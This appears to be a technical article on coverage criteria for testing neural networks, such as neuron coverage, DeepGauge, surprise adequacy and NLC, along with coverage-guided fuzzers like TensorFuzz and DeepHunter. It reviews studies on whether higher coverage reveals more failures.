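| b | (−1, 1) | y |
| a and b | (0.25, 0.25) | x + y |
| a and c | (3, −1) | 2 − x − 2y |
| b and c | (−1, 3) | 2 − 2x − y |
| a, b and c | (2, 2) | 2 − x − y |

The eighth combination, with only c on, cannot occur because two negative numbers never add up to more than 1.

The input (2, 2) switches on all three neurons. This single test therefore gives 100% neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test switches on, but it reaches only one of the seven regions. Branch coverage in software is stricter because it also requires the "no" side of each if-statement. Adding the input (−1, −1), which switches every neuron off, would meet that requirement too but leave five regions untested.

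### Counting the regions

For one layer of m neurons and n inputs, the number of regions is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. The formula assumes that the boundaries are in no special position, such as parallel to one another. With three neurons and two inputs, it gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a drawing of a network with three neurons in its first layer and one in its second. The boundaries of the first-layer neurons are three lines that divide the input space into seven regions. The second-layer neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses one of these lines, because one of that neuron's inputs switches on or off there. In the drawing, this boundary forms a ring through six of the seven regions and splits each in two, making 13 regions in total.

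Hanin and Rolnick found that real networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, which can grow exponentially with the number of layers. They estimate that a network with N neurons and n inputs has at most about Nⁿ/n! regions on average, however the neurons are divided into layers, provided N is much larger than n. They trained networks of 96 neurons to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task for which extra regions should help. For these networks, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, compared with 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, conceivable on-off patterns. The networks began with about as many regions as estimated, and training increased the number by only a small factor.

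Gaines and Bi later counted every region in small trained networks, so the estimate can be checked against their results. The networks in the table had five inputs and 16 neurons per layer.

| Layers | Neurons | Regions counted (average) | Estimate, N⁵/5! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6,885 | 8,738 |
| 2 | 32 | 269,000 | 280,000 |
| 3 | 48 | 1.8 million | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 64 | 5.0 million | 8.9 million |

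The estimate is always within a factor of two. It gives about 1.8 trillion for a network with 128 neurons and eight inputs that predicted house prices. Gaines and Bi stopped their count for that network at 8 million. Several groups have written algorithms for exact counting, but *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the problem is computationally hard in general.

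Even these numbers are small because the networks have so few inputs, whereas a picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. When inputs outnumber neurons, Hanin and Rolnick's upper limit rises to 2ᴺ, and a single layer of 96 neurons produces all 2⁹⁶ patterns, though some may require pixel values that no picture has. A fuzzer that treated each new pattern as new coverage would therefore probably keep almost every picture it made. Software testers count edges instead of whole paths for the same reason.

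### What a region leaves open

Testing one input in a region does not show that the network is right throughout it. Suppose the three-neuron network answers "yes" when its output is positive and "no" when it is negative. At (0.6, 0.6) all three neurons are on and the output is 0.8, so the network answers "yes". At (2, 2) the same neurons are on but the output is −2, so it answers "no". If "yes" is correct for both inputs, the network is right at the first and wrong at the second, although both are in the same region.

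Entering a new region is also weaker evidence of new behaviour than taking a new edge. A ReLU neuron's output starts at zero when it switches on, so its effect grows gradually, whereas an if-statement can jump to a different calculation. For example, neuron c is about to switch on at (0.5, 0.5), and the functions on either side of that boundary, x + y and 2 − x − y, both equal 1 there.

Language models weaken the analogy further through attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. It gives each token a score s and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

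wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. With two tokens that score 2 and 1, the weights are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and about 99.995% and 0.005% at 0.1. Every token gets some weight at any temperature above zero. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, recover regions that can be counted by letting the temperature approach zero, where the top-scoring token takes all the weight. They show that this simplified version approximates real attention well when one score is clearly the highest. When several tokens share the weight, there is no boundary where one formula replaces another.

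Many networks also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. One of them, the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−s)), is positive for every s. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that if "on" means above zero, one input gives a sigmoid network nearly 100% neuron coverage. An equally good network that uses tanh, another smooth function, would score much lower on the same input because tanh can be negative. A tester can choose a higher threshold, but the network's calculation doesn't change when an activation crosses that threshold.

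### Experts as branches

Mixture-of-experts layers do make a discrete choice. For each token, a router picks the k experts (blocks of weights) with the highest scores, and only those run. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it.

Unlike a ReLU neuron, an expert can have a large effect the moment it switches on. Suppose two experts are tied for the last place, each with a weight of 0.2, and one would output 3 and the other −1. A tiny change in the input can determine which one is used, and so whether 0.6 or −0.2 is added to the sum. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) suggests that training should try out alternative experts mainly on inputs near such ties. A fuzzer might concentrate on those inputs for the same reason.

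*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) calls the sequence of experts that a token passes through an expert path. Counting only the top-ranked expert in each layer, a model with 24 layers of 16 experts has 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, possible paths. Models that use more experts at once have far more. Gemma4-26B-A4B runs 8 of 128 experts in a layer, plus one that all tokens share (*Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, 2026), and there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose those 8. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) proves that routing can multiply the number of linear regions in a network by a factor of this kind.

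Tokens take only a tiny fraction of the possible paths. Even so, when Gu and colleagues tested about 7 million tokens, the paths were as varied as roughly 5 million equally common paths would be. The most that 7 million tokens could take is 7 million paths, so many of them probably took a path that no other token in the sample took. A text of a thousand tokens takes a thousand paths. But most of the differences between paths may not matter much. When the researchers continued training one model with only its 500 most common early paths allowed, it averaged 48.9% on a set of language tests, compared with 48.7% for the unrestricted model.

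It is also unclear how much two tokens have in common when they use the same expert. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For each expert in one layer, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the expert would run, and grouped these features by meaning. The 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one group for an expert devoted to a single subject and about 16.6 for random assignment. A test that reaches an expert with medical text may therefore reveal little about what the same expert does with computer code. Whole paths seem more specific than single experts. Gu and colleagues found paths that mostly handled punctuation, names of people, or verbs like "said".

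### Measuring neurons one at a time

The researchers who first proposed coverage criteria for neural networks tested much smaller models, mainly image classifiers. Neuron coverage came first, in 2017, as part of DeepXplore. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, it is

NC(T) = (number of neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons).

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate, can easily be made high. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 randomly chosen pictures of digits activated nearly every neuron in one digit classifier.

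DeepGauge, published in 2018, replaced the single threshold with the range of values that each neuron takes on the training data.

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections. It is the number of sections that the tests reach, divided by k times the number of neurons.
- Boundary coverage counts how often the tests push a neuron above high or below low at least once. It divides that count by twice the number of neurons.
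- Strong activation coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above high.
- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

Suppose training produced activations from 0 to 10 in one neuron, and four tests produce 1, 1.5, 9 and 12. For this neuron alone, the criteria give the following scores.

| Criterion | What the tests reached | Score |
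|---|---|---|
| neuron coverage, threshold 0 | above 0 | 100% |
| k-multisection, k = 5 | 0–2 and 8–10, out of five sections | 40% |
| boundary | above 10 but not below 0 | 50% |
| strong activation | above 10 | 100% |

A finer division takes more memory. Byun and colleagues calculate that with 100 sections per neuron, recording the coverage of one test on a network of 100 million neurons would take 1.25 GB. All these criteria except top-k treat each neuron separately, so they do not detect new combinations of familiar activations. In the three-neuron example, the inputs (2, 2) and (−1, −1) would again leave most combinations untried.

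### A rule from aviation software

Another group of researchers adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a rule for testing flight software. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose an alarm should sound only when a plane is flying low with its wheels up. One test makes both conditions true, and the alarm must sound. A second test changes only the height, and a third changes only the wheels. The alarm must stay silent in both.

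The version for neural networks, sign-sign coverage, treats neurons in one layer as the conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Let s(n, x) be +1 if neuron n is on for input x and −1 if it is off. Two inputs x and x′ cover the pair formed by neuron n and neuron m in the next layer if

s(n, x) ≠ s(n, x′), s(m, x) ≠ s(m, x′), and s(q, x) = s(q, x′) for every other neuron q in n's layer.

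The coverage is the share of such pairs that the tests cover. As an example, we can add a fourth neuron, d, to the small network, with a + b − 2c as its input. At (2, 2) this sum is −2, so d is off. At (0.25, 0.25) the sum is 0.5, so d is on, and c is the only one of the first three neurons to have changed state. These two inputs cover the pair of c and d. Comparing (−1, 3) and (3, −1) with (2, 2) covers the pairs of a and d and of b and d. Four tests therefore cover all three pairs and visit four of the seven regions, compared with one test and one region for neuron coverage.

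The rule becomes impractical in large networks. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons form a million pairs, and each pair needs two inputs that switch one neuron in the first layer while leaving the other 999 unchanged. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, judged the calculation infeasible for modern networks and left it out of their experiments.

### Measuring a whole layer

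Surprise adequacy scores an input by how unusual its activations are compared with those of the training data. One version uses a ratio of distances. Suppose a network classifies a new picture as a cat. The tester lists the activations of one layer for the picture and finds the training picture of a cat whose list is most similar. From that cat, the tester then finds the most similar training picture of anything else. The score is

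surprise = (distance from new picture to nearest cat) / (distance from that cat to nearest non-cat).

If the new picture is at a distance of 3 from the nearest known cat, and that cat is at a distance of 6 from the nearest picture of another class, the surprise is 0.5. If the first distance is 9 instead, the surprise is 1.5. To turn the scores into coverage, the tester chooses a maximum score, divides the range from zero to that maximum into buckets, and reports the share of buckets that the tests reach. For each test, this version has to search the activations of all the training data. With a million training images, Yuan and colleagues needed over 12 hours to score one set of tests.

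Their own proposal, neural coverage or NLC, measures how the activations in a layer vary together. For neurons i and j with activations aᵢ and aⱼ, the covariance over all tests is

cov(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − average of aᵢ) · (aⱼ − average of aⱼ).

It is positive if the two activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its activation spreads. For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up the sizes of all m² covariances, ignoring minus signs, and divides by m². The score of the network is the sum over its layers:

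NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|.

This formula requires no threshold or number of sections, and it responds to combinations of activations, but it does not always reward new ones. Suppose two tests give a pair of neurons the activations (0, 0) and (2, 2). Both variances and the covariance are 1, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Adding tests with (0, 2) and (2, 0) covers every combination of 0 and 2, but the covariance drops to 0 and the score drops to 0.5. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the score can fall, and they update it only when it rises. A fuzzer following this rule would discard both new tests. The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to tell how much remains untested.

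Byun and colleagues measure coverage of the network's inputs instead of its neurons. They train a separate network to compress each picture into a few numbers and rebuild the picture from them. They divide each number's range into k sections, so d numbers give kᵈ cells, and coverage is the share of cells that the tests reach. The separate network can generate a picture for an uncovered cell, which helps a tester decide what to try next, while an uncovered neuron gives little idea. In a demonstration with 100 cells, they deliberately left out all pictures of the digits 2 and 6, and some of the uncovered cells corresponded to those digits.

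### TensorFuzz

Two tools from 2018 used activations to guide a fuzzer. Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz follows the loop of an ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer but tracks activations instead of edges. If it kept every input with a new list of activations, it would keep nearly all of them, so it looks for the most similar list already stored. It keeps input x if

distance(A(x), A(z)) > L for every stored input z,

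where A(x) is the list of activations for x and L is a distance the tester chooses. Suppose L is 1 and the stored lists are (0, 0) and (3, 4). An input with activations (0.5, 0.5) is only 0.7 from the first, so TensorFuzz discards it. An input with (2, 0) is 2 from the first and 4.1 from the second, so it becomes a seed. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the network's final scores or the layer before them.

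In one of three comparisons with random search, TensorFuzz looked for a picture that would make a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula return "not a number". It found one in all ten runs, while ten random searches of 100,000 pictures each found none. The fault probably appears when the network's scores become extreme. If so, a fuzzer that keeps any picture with unusual scores can approach the fault in steps, as an ordinary fuzzer approaches the word "FUZZ".

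The second task was to find disagreements between a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers and a copy that used 16-bit ones. The two agreed on all 10,000 standard test pictures. For 70% of the pictures it started from, TensorFuzz found an altered version on which the two disagreed. Random search found none with the same number of changes. TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4, a large change if brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does.

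The third task used a small language model that was trained on Shakespeare and wrote one character at a time. TensorFuzz added, deleted or replaced characters in the prompt to try to make the model produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz triggered six of them and random search triggered one. Both methods also made the model repeat a word too many times in a row, so that failure could be found without guidance.

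### DeepHunter

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, combined activation coverage with metamorphic testing. Their fuzzer changed a picture's contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or shifted, scaled, slanted or rotated it, and counted an error if the network's answer changed. Repeated small changes can make a picture unrecognisable, so DeepHunter shifted, scaled, slanted or rotated each one at most once. It also let pixels take any value only if a small share of them differed from the reference picture. Otherwise, each pixel had to stay within a fixed distance of its old value.

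DeepHunter chose which pictures to keep by dividing the range of each neuron's activation into buckets, an idea the researchers took from AFL's buckets for loop counts. It discarded pictures whose activations fell only into buckets that earlier pictures had reached. The researchers fuzzed seven image classifiers for 24 hours with each of six criteria: the four DeepGauge criteria above, neuron coverage, and a criterion that counts the k least active neurons in each layer. The coverage figures below are averages over the seven networks, and the last column gives the total number of pictures that caused errors.

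| Criterion guiding the fuzzer | Coverage at the start | Coverage after fuzzing | Pictures causing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| strong activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| k most active | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| k least active | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

The largest gain in coverage did not come with the most errors. On one network, DeepHunter found no errors when guided by neuron coverage. Neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches of pictures, so DeepHunter kept no new seeds and could only make single changes to the old ones. The table does not show how many errors the same changes would have produced without coverage guidance.

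Xie and colleagues also ran the generated pictures on compressed copies of the networks, which stored their weights in 16 bits instead of 32. The original seeds had revealed no differences between the networks and their copies, but the generated pictures revealed some for all seven networks, from a few dozen for several of the smaller ones to more than 58,000 for the largest under one criterion.

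### Do inputs with the same coverage fail together?

DeepHunter discards a picture when its activations fall into buckets that earlier inputs already covered. This relies on the assumption that inputs with the same coverage tend to fail or succeed together, which Xie and colleagues make explicit by treating each bucket as an "equivalent class". A coverage criterion needs this assumption to hold to be useful, so that one test can stand for many.

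Suppose a criterion sorts all possible inputs into 1,000 groups, and a fuzzer reaches 100% coverage by testing one input from each. If every input in ten of the groups fails and no input in the others does, the fuzzer finds all ten groups. If one of those groups contains only one in a million ordinary inputs, 1,000 random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of reaching it. But if 1% of the inputs in every group fail, the fuzzer finds about ten failures, and 1,000 random tests would find just as many. Every group would still contain inputs that fail, despite the full coverage.

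Ordinary software only partly meets the assumption that inputs in the same group fail or succeed together. The restaurant-bill program crashes whenever both guests have left, whatever the bill, but the division in GitHub's web server fails for only one padding value in 4.3 billion. In a neural network, the groups can easily be too broad, as when (0.6, 0.6) and (2, 2) switch on the same three neurons but get opposite answers. The groups can also be too narrow. If nearly every picture has its own activation pattern, nearly every group contains just one picture, so a passing test gives no evidence about any other picture.

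## Do tests that cover more neurons find more failures?

Researchers supported several of the first coverage criteria for neural networks with the same kind of experiment. They took a set of ordinary pictures and added an equal number of adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Coverage rose, and they concluded that coverage reflects how well a test set reveals errors. But it might have risen just because the set had doubled in size.

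*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) checked this for k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's activation range into sections and counts those the tests reach. The paper used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Test set | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary photographs | 58.5% |
| the same, plus 5,000 adversarial examples | 63.8% |
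| the same, plus 5,000 more ordinary photographs | 64.5% |

The ordinary photographs added slightly more coverage than the adversarial ones. A fair comparison therefore needs test sets of equal size, as with code coverage.

### Early doubts

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li and others, 2019) reports a preliminary study on two datasets. Li and others suspected that tools which search for adversarial examples succeed more because of that search than because of coverage.

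Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether networks tested more thoroughly are also more robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes to their inputs. They trained 25 networks to classify digits or small photographs, attacked them with three methods, and retrained them on the resulting adversarial examples to get 75 more. They then measured all 100 networks on eight coverage criteria, two robustness metrics and 15 other attack and defence metrics.

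One robustness measure is an upper limit on how much a network can magnify a change in its input. It is the product of the limits for each layer, so three layers that can each at most double a change give a limit of eight. The other estimates the smallest input change that could alter the network's answer. Dong and colleagues compared two measures by counting how many pairs of networks both put in the same order. Coverage and robustness agreed only to a limited extent. But this result concerns the quality of networks, and a test set can reveal many failures even if nobody uses it to improve the network.

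### Test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues tested directly whether test sets with higher coverage find more failures. They used nine combinations of network and dataset, including two networks that classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection, two that steer cars and one that recognises spoken words. For each combination they built hundreds of test sets of equal size, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They ranked the sets by coverage and by the share of inputs the network got wrong, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For the five criteria based on single neurons, the correlation seldom exceeded 0.4 and was often negative.

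They also built sets from ordinary inputs alone. Of the 61 correlations for these sets, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and 3 were negative. The correlations were weak partly because the sets differed too little in their number of errors for any measure to predict the differences easily. The digit classifier labeled about 98.7% of pictures correctly, so a set of 1,000 contained about 13 errors, and chance typically changed that number by only three or four.

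### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

In these experiments, coverage varied as a by-product of how the researchers put the sets together. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised it deliberately. They started with two standard attacks, which search for a small change δ that makes a network misclassify picture x, and added a term that rewards activating the neurons of a layer more evenly. Leaving out the attacks' own rules for keeping δ small, the search tries to maximise

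error(x + δ) − λ · unevenness(x + δ),

where λ sets the weight of the new term. With a threshold of 0.2, the original pictures covered 23% of the neurons on average, and the modified attacks raised this figure by about a sixth.

The researchers made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for six classifiers and two steering networks. The attacks succeeded less often as λ increased.

| λ | Pictures that caused an error |
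|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

They also measured whether the pictures still looked natural and whether the network's answers were spread evenly over the classes. For naturalness, they compared features that another network extracted from the altered and original pictures. For evenness, they used a formula from ecology:

evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) / ln(number of classes),

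where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each class. Ten equally common answers give an evenness of 1. If half of the answers fall in one class and the rest are spread equally over the other nine, the evenness is 0.78. A low value means that the tests push the network towards a few answers and leave its other behaviour largely untried.

The table shows how neuron coverage correlated with each quality in 64 combinations of attack, network, threshold and measure.

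| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| failures found | 2 | 33 |
| naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| evenness of answers | 3 | 21 |

Some classes activate more neurons than others to begin with, so raising coverage pushed the altered pictures towards those classes.

The negative correlations with failures are weaker evidence against neuron coverage than they seem. A search with two goals usually does worse at each, so the attacks would probably have lost some success whatever the second goal was. Still, if covering more neurons exposed more failures, the two goals would have supported each other. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

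### Coverage against gradients

Shenao Yan and others compared DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer for image classifiers, with an attack that follows the gradient. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated their study with a larger network, satellite pictures of higher resolution and a second, simpler attack. The simpler attack changes every pixel by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the network's error:

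x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x).

If ε is 0.03, a pixel's brightness changes from 0.50 to 0.53 or 0.47. The stronger attack repeats this step several times, starting from a slightly randomised picture.

Both studies found that following the gradient exposes more failures than DeepHunter does. This is unsurprising, because the gradient shows which way to change each pixel, whereas DeepHunter tries random changes and uses coverage only to decide which results to keep. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

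In a cleaner test, Yang and colleagues collected pictures that DeepHunter's transformations had made a network misclassify, and separated those that raised coverage from those that did not. They retrained networks on one group or the other and compared the results on 11 measures of quality, such as the error rate on adversarial examples and the network's confidence in its wrong answers. None of the differences was statistically significant. The probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large ranged from 8% to 49% across the measures. The test did not clearly show that failing pictures were more useful for retraining if they raised coverage, though it could have missed a small benefit.

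DeepHunter and the gradient attacks did find different kinds of failures. Retraining a network on examples from the gradient attacks did not correct the failures DeepHunter had found, and retraining on DeepHunter's examples did not protect against the gradient attacks. Shenao Yan and others had attributed this to changes such as rotation and blurring, which the gradient attacks cannot make. Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to changes in contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels, and retraining with the gradient attacks still did not correct the failures it found, so the reason remains unclear. Testers have reason to use both kinds of search, but the result does not show that coverage guidance causes the difference.

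### What the criteria do measure

*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of Chen and colleagues' study, offers the best defence of the criteria. Yan and colleagues tested eight criteria on ten combinations of network and dataset. They considered the number of classes in a test set as well as the share of errors. The table gives the correlations for a digit classifier with one method of making adversarial examples. The two surprise criteria measure how unusual an input's activations are, one by their estimated probability given the training data and the other by their distance from that data.

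| Criterion | Share of errors, all digits in the set | Number of different digits | Share of errors, one digit in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron coverage | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| top-k coverage | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| k-multisection coverage | −0.94 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| surprise (probability) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| surprise (distance) | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

Neuron coverage therefore reflects how many classes a test set contains. The correlation of 0.99 somewhat overstates the relationship, because it compares only ten medians, one for each number of digit classes, and taking medians removes most of the noise. But the pattern makes sense, since different classes rely partly on different neurons.

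The same explanation accounts for the last column. In a set made only of 3s, the pictures that the network misreads as 8s or 5s activate neurons that ordinary 3s do not, so more errors mean more coverage. If the set also contains 8s and 5s, those digits already cover these neurons. The negative result for k-multisection coverage has a different cause. Inputs that cause errors tend to push activations towards the ends of their ranges, so in a set with many errors, the activations fall into a few sections and leave the middle ones empty.

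Yan and colleagues conclude that neuron-based criteria and surprise criteria complement each other. They suggest starting a fuzzer from one class at a time and guiding it with neuron-based criteria until the failures are varied enough, then using surprise to find more errors.

Their case for surprise is weakened by the mix of inputs they used. All the inputs that the network classified correctly were ordinary, while many of those it got wrong were adversarial. Sets with more errors therefore contained more adversarial inputs, and surprise may have tracked those inputs rather than the errors. In the earlier version of the study, the correlation between probability-based surprise and errors on digits was 0.91 for the mixed sets but only 0.12 for the ordinary ones. Some of that drop is due to the small number of errors in the ordinary sets, but how much can't be determined from the data.

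Surprise coverage also depends heavily on the maximum surprise score the tester allows. This limit is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of traffic signs. When Chen and colleagues excluded the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation between surprise coverage and the share of adversarial examples fell from 0.91 to −0.21 on digits. The excluded tenth probably contained both irrelevant pictures and real failures, and nobody has a reliable rule for setting the limit.

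### The dispute over NLC

To avoid the faults of older criteria, Yuan and colleagues designed NLC, which measures how the activations in a layer vary together. They set out eight requirements for such criteria, and NLC performed strongly in their experiments, published in 2023. A 2026 review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, challenges their theory and evidence.

One objection is that adding a test can lower the score. Code coverage never falls this way, because a line that one test has run stays covered whatever the other tests do. To prevent the drop, Yuan and colleagues update the score only when it rises, but the score can then depend on the order of the tests, as it does for the four tests in the earlier two-neuron example.

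| Order of the tests | Score after each test | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (2, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0) | 0, 1, then both others rejected | 1 |
| (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2), (2, 0) | 0, 0.25, 0.67, then the last rejected | 0.67 |

The same four tests get a score of 1 or 0.67 depending on their order. A fuzzer would also keep only two of them in the first order, but three in the second.

The review also argues that NLC could take fuller account of the properties of the covariance matrix from which it is calculated. Another objection concerns the ground truth of the experiments. Researchers check a criterion's ranking of test sets against the ranking they believe is correct, and if they are wrong, a criterion can do well by making the same mistake. Despite these objections, NLC may still be useful for guiding a fuzzer, which may benefit from a signal that is often right. The objections matter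 more when someone reports an NLC score as evidence of how thoroughly a network has been tested, since shuffling the tests could change the score.

### Seven criteria, similar results

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven criteria for guiding a fuzzer. Each was tested with three ways of choosing seeds on four datasets, for a total of 84 configurations. The fuzzer started from pictures that a network classified correctly and applied changes such as fog, rain, blur and different lighting. It ran for up to 15,000 rounds and set aside every altered picture that the network misclassified.

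The criteria varied widely in how much computation they required. Class dispersion, which measures how far an input's activations in one late layer lie from the average for its class, required the least. K-multisection coverage required the most, because the fuzzer had to track 1,500 sections for every neuron.

| Guiding criterion | Average time per run | Time on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| class dispersion | 2.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
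| neuron coverage | 18.6 hours | 40 hours |
| k-multisection coverage | 52.5 hours | 156 hours |

The results differed much less. The next table shows the neuron coverage the misclassified pictures achieved when neuron coverage guided the search and when class dispersion did.

| Pictures | Guided by neuron coverage | Guided by class dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 74.6% | 75.8% |
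| house numbers | 76.5% | 81.1% |
| traffic signs | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 63.1% | 66.2% |

On all four datasets, a fuzzer that ignored neuron coverage reached higher coverage than one that tried to increase it. The choice of criterion made little difference to the results of retraining, which raised accuracy on misclassified pictures outside the training set from about 3% to 80% on average.

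The choice of seeds mattered more. Under TensorFuzz's rule, which favours recent additions to the queue, only 7% of the original pictures led to a failure. DeepHunter's rule, which makes the fuzzer less likely to choose seeds it has used often, raised this to 65%. A new rule that limits how often the fuzzer can use the descendants of one picture reached 78%. Networks retrained on the failures from TensorFuzz's rule lost 21 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures, probably because they had overfitted to the few originals behind those failures. With the other two rules, the loss was small or absent on most datasets.

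All 84 configurations used some coverage criterion, so the experiment cannot show how much coverage guidance helps to find failures. If seven different criteria lead to much the same result, the fog, blur and other changes to the pictures may cause most of the failures, whichever criterion is used. To find out, Vekariya and colleagues would need to run the same fuzzer with no criterion, or with one that keeps pictures at random.

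### What counts as a failure

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | the network and its training data | robustness of the network |
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | the weight of coverage in an attack | errors, naturalness, evenness of answers |
| Chen and colleagues | the mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs | share of errors in the test set |
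| Yan and colleagues | the share of errors and the number of classes | share of errors, number of classes |
| Yang and colleagues | whether the added examples raised coverage | quality of the retrained network |
| Vekariya and colleagues | the criterion and the choice of seeds | cost, coverage, accuracy after retraining |

The correlation between neuron coverage and errors can even change sign depending on how the test pictures are altered. For one steering network, Yan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 when parts of the pictures were blocked out and −0.76 when the lighting was changed. Two studies that each used only one of these changes would have reached opposite conclusions.

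Most of the studies count adversarial examples as failures, and many of these are inputs that no camera would produce. They matter for systems that an attacker may try to fool, but they are weaker evidence of how often a network fails in normal use. A coverage criterion could be good at detecting adversarial failures and poor at detecting those that occur in normal use.

Other altered pictures may not be fair tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues let one of their attacks change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even in colour photographs, while Yang and colleagues allowed about 0.06 for photographs from the same collection. The simplest gradient attack does nothing to keep the altered picture close to the original, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it sometimes produces irrelevant pictures. With that attack, the criteria that count activations outside the normal range correlated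 better with errors, quite possibly because the pictures were so strange.

Vekariya and colleagues set no strict limit on pixel changes, because fog or a change in lighting affects the whole picture. In one of their examples, the network read a house number that is clearly a 6 as a 5 after an automatic change in contrast. But several of their criteria keep a picture only if its activations are further from the training data than those of the picture it came from. Repeating this step could lead to difficult but realistic conditions, or to pictures that nobody could recognise. On traffic signs, the average distance from the centre of the class rose from 56 for the original test pictures to about 193 for the generated failures, whichever criterion guided the fuzzer.

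The share of valid pictures can change which fuzzer looks better. Suppose one reports 1,000 failures and people can still recognise 30% of the pictures, while another reports 600 and people can recognise 80%. The first has found 300 usable failures and the second 480.

One fault can also cause many failures. Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzer generated more than 1.5 million misclassified pictures from about 54,000 originals, and many of them surely share a cause. AFL can group crashes by the edges they take, but there is no such simple rule for networks. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that neither their study nor earlier ones separated errors with different causes, because that would take a lot of manual work. A criterion might therefore lead to a wider variety of faults without increasing the number of failures, and these experiments would have missed it.

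### Judging, searching and labelling

Testers might use a coverage criterion to judge a finished test set, to guide a search for new tests, or to choose which unlabelled inputs a person should label. Evidence about one use does not show whether the criterion works for the others.

The neuron-based criteria have little support as a way to judge a test set. Among sets of equal size, they mostly reflect how many classes a set contains, which a tester can count directly. They would be more useful if they revealed variety within a class, such as unusual handwriting or cars seen from above. Yan and colleagues propose measuring this diversity in future work.

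A criterion can guide a search without measuring thoroughness, as long as it picks out inputs worth changing further. TensorFuzz used one this way to find a numerical error that random search missed. Nobody has shown a comparable advantage for ordinary misclassifications. A fair comparison would give each method the same computing time instead of the same number of rounds. On CIFAR-100, a fuzzer guided by class dispersion could complete about 74 runs in the time that one guided by k-multisection coverage needs for one.

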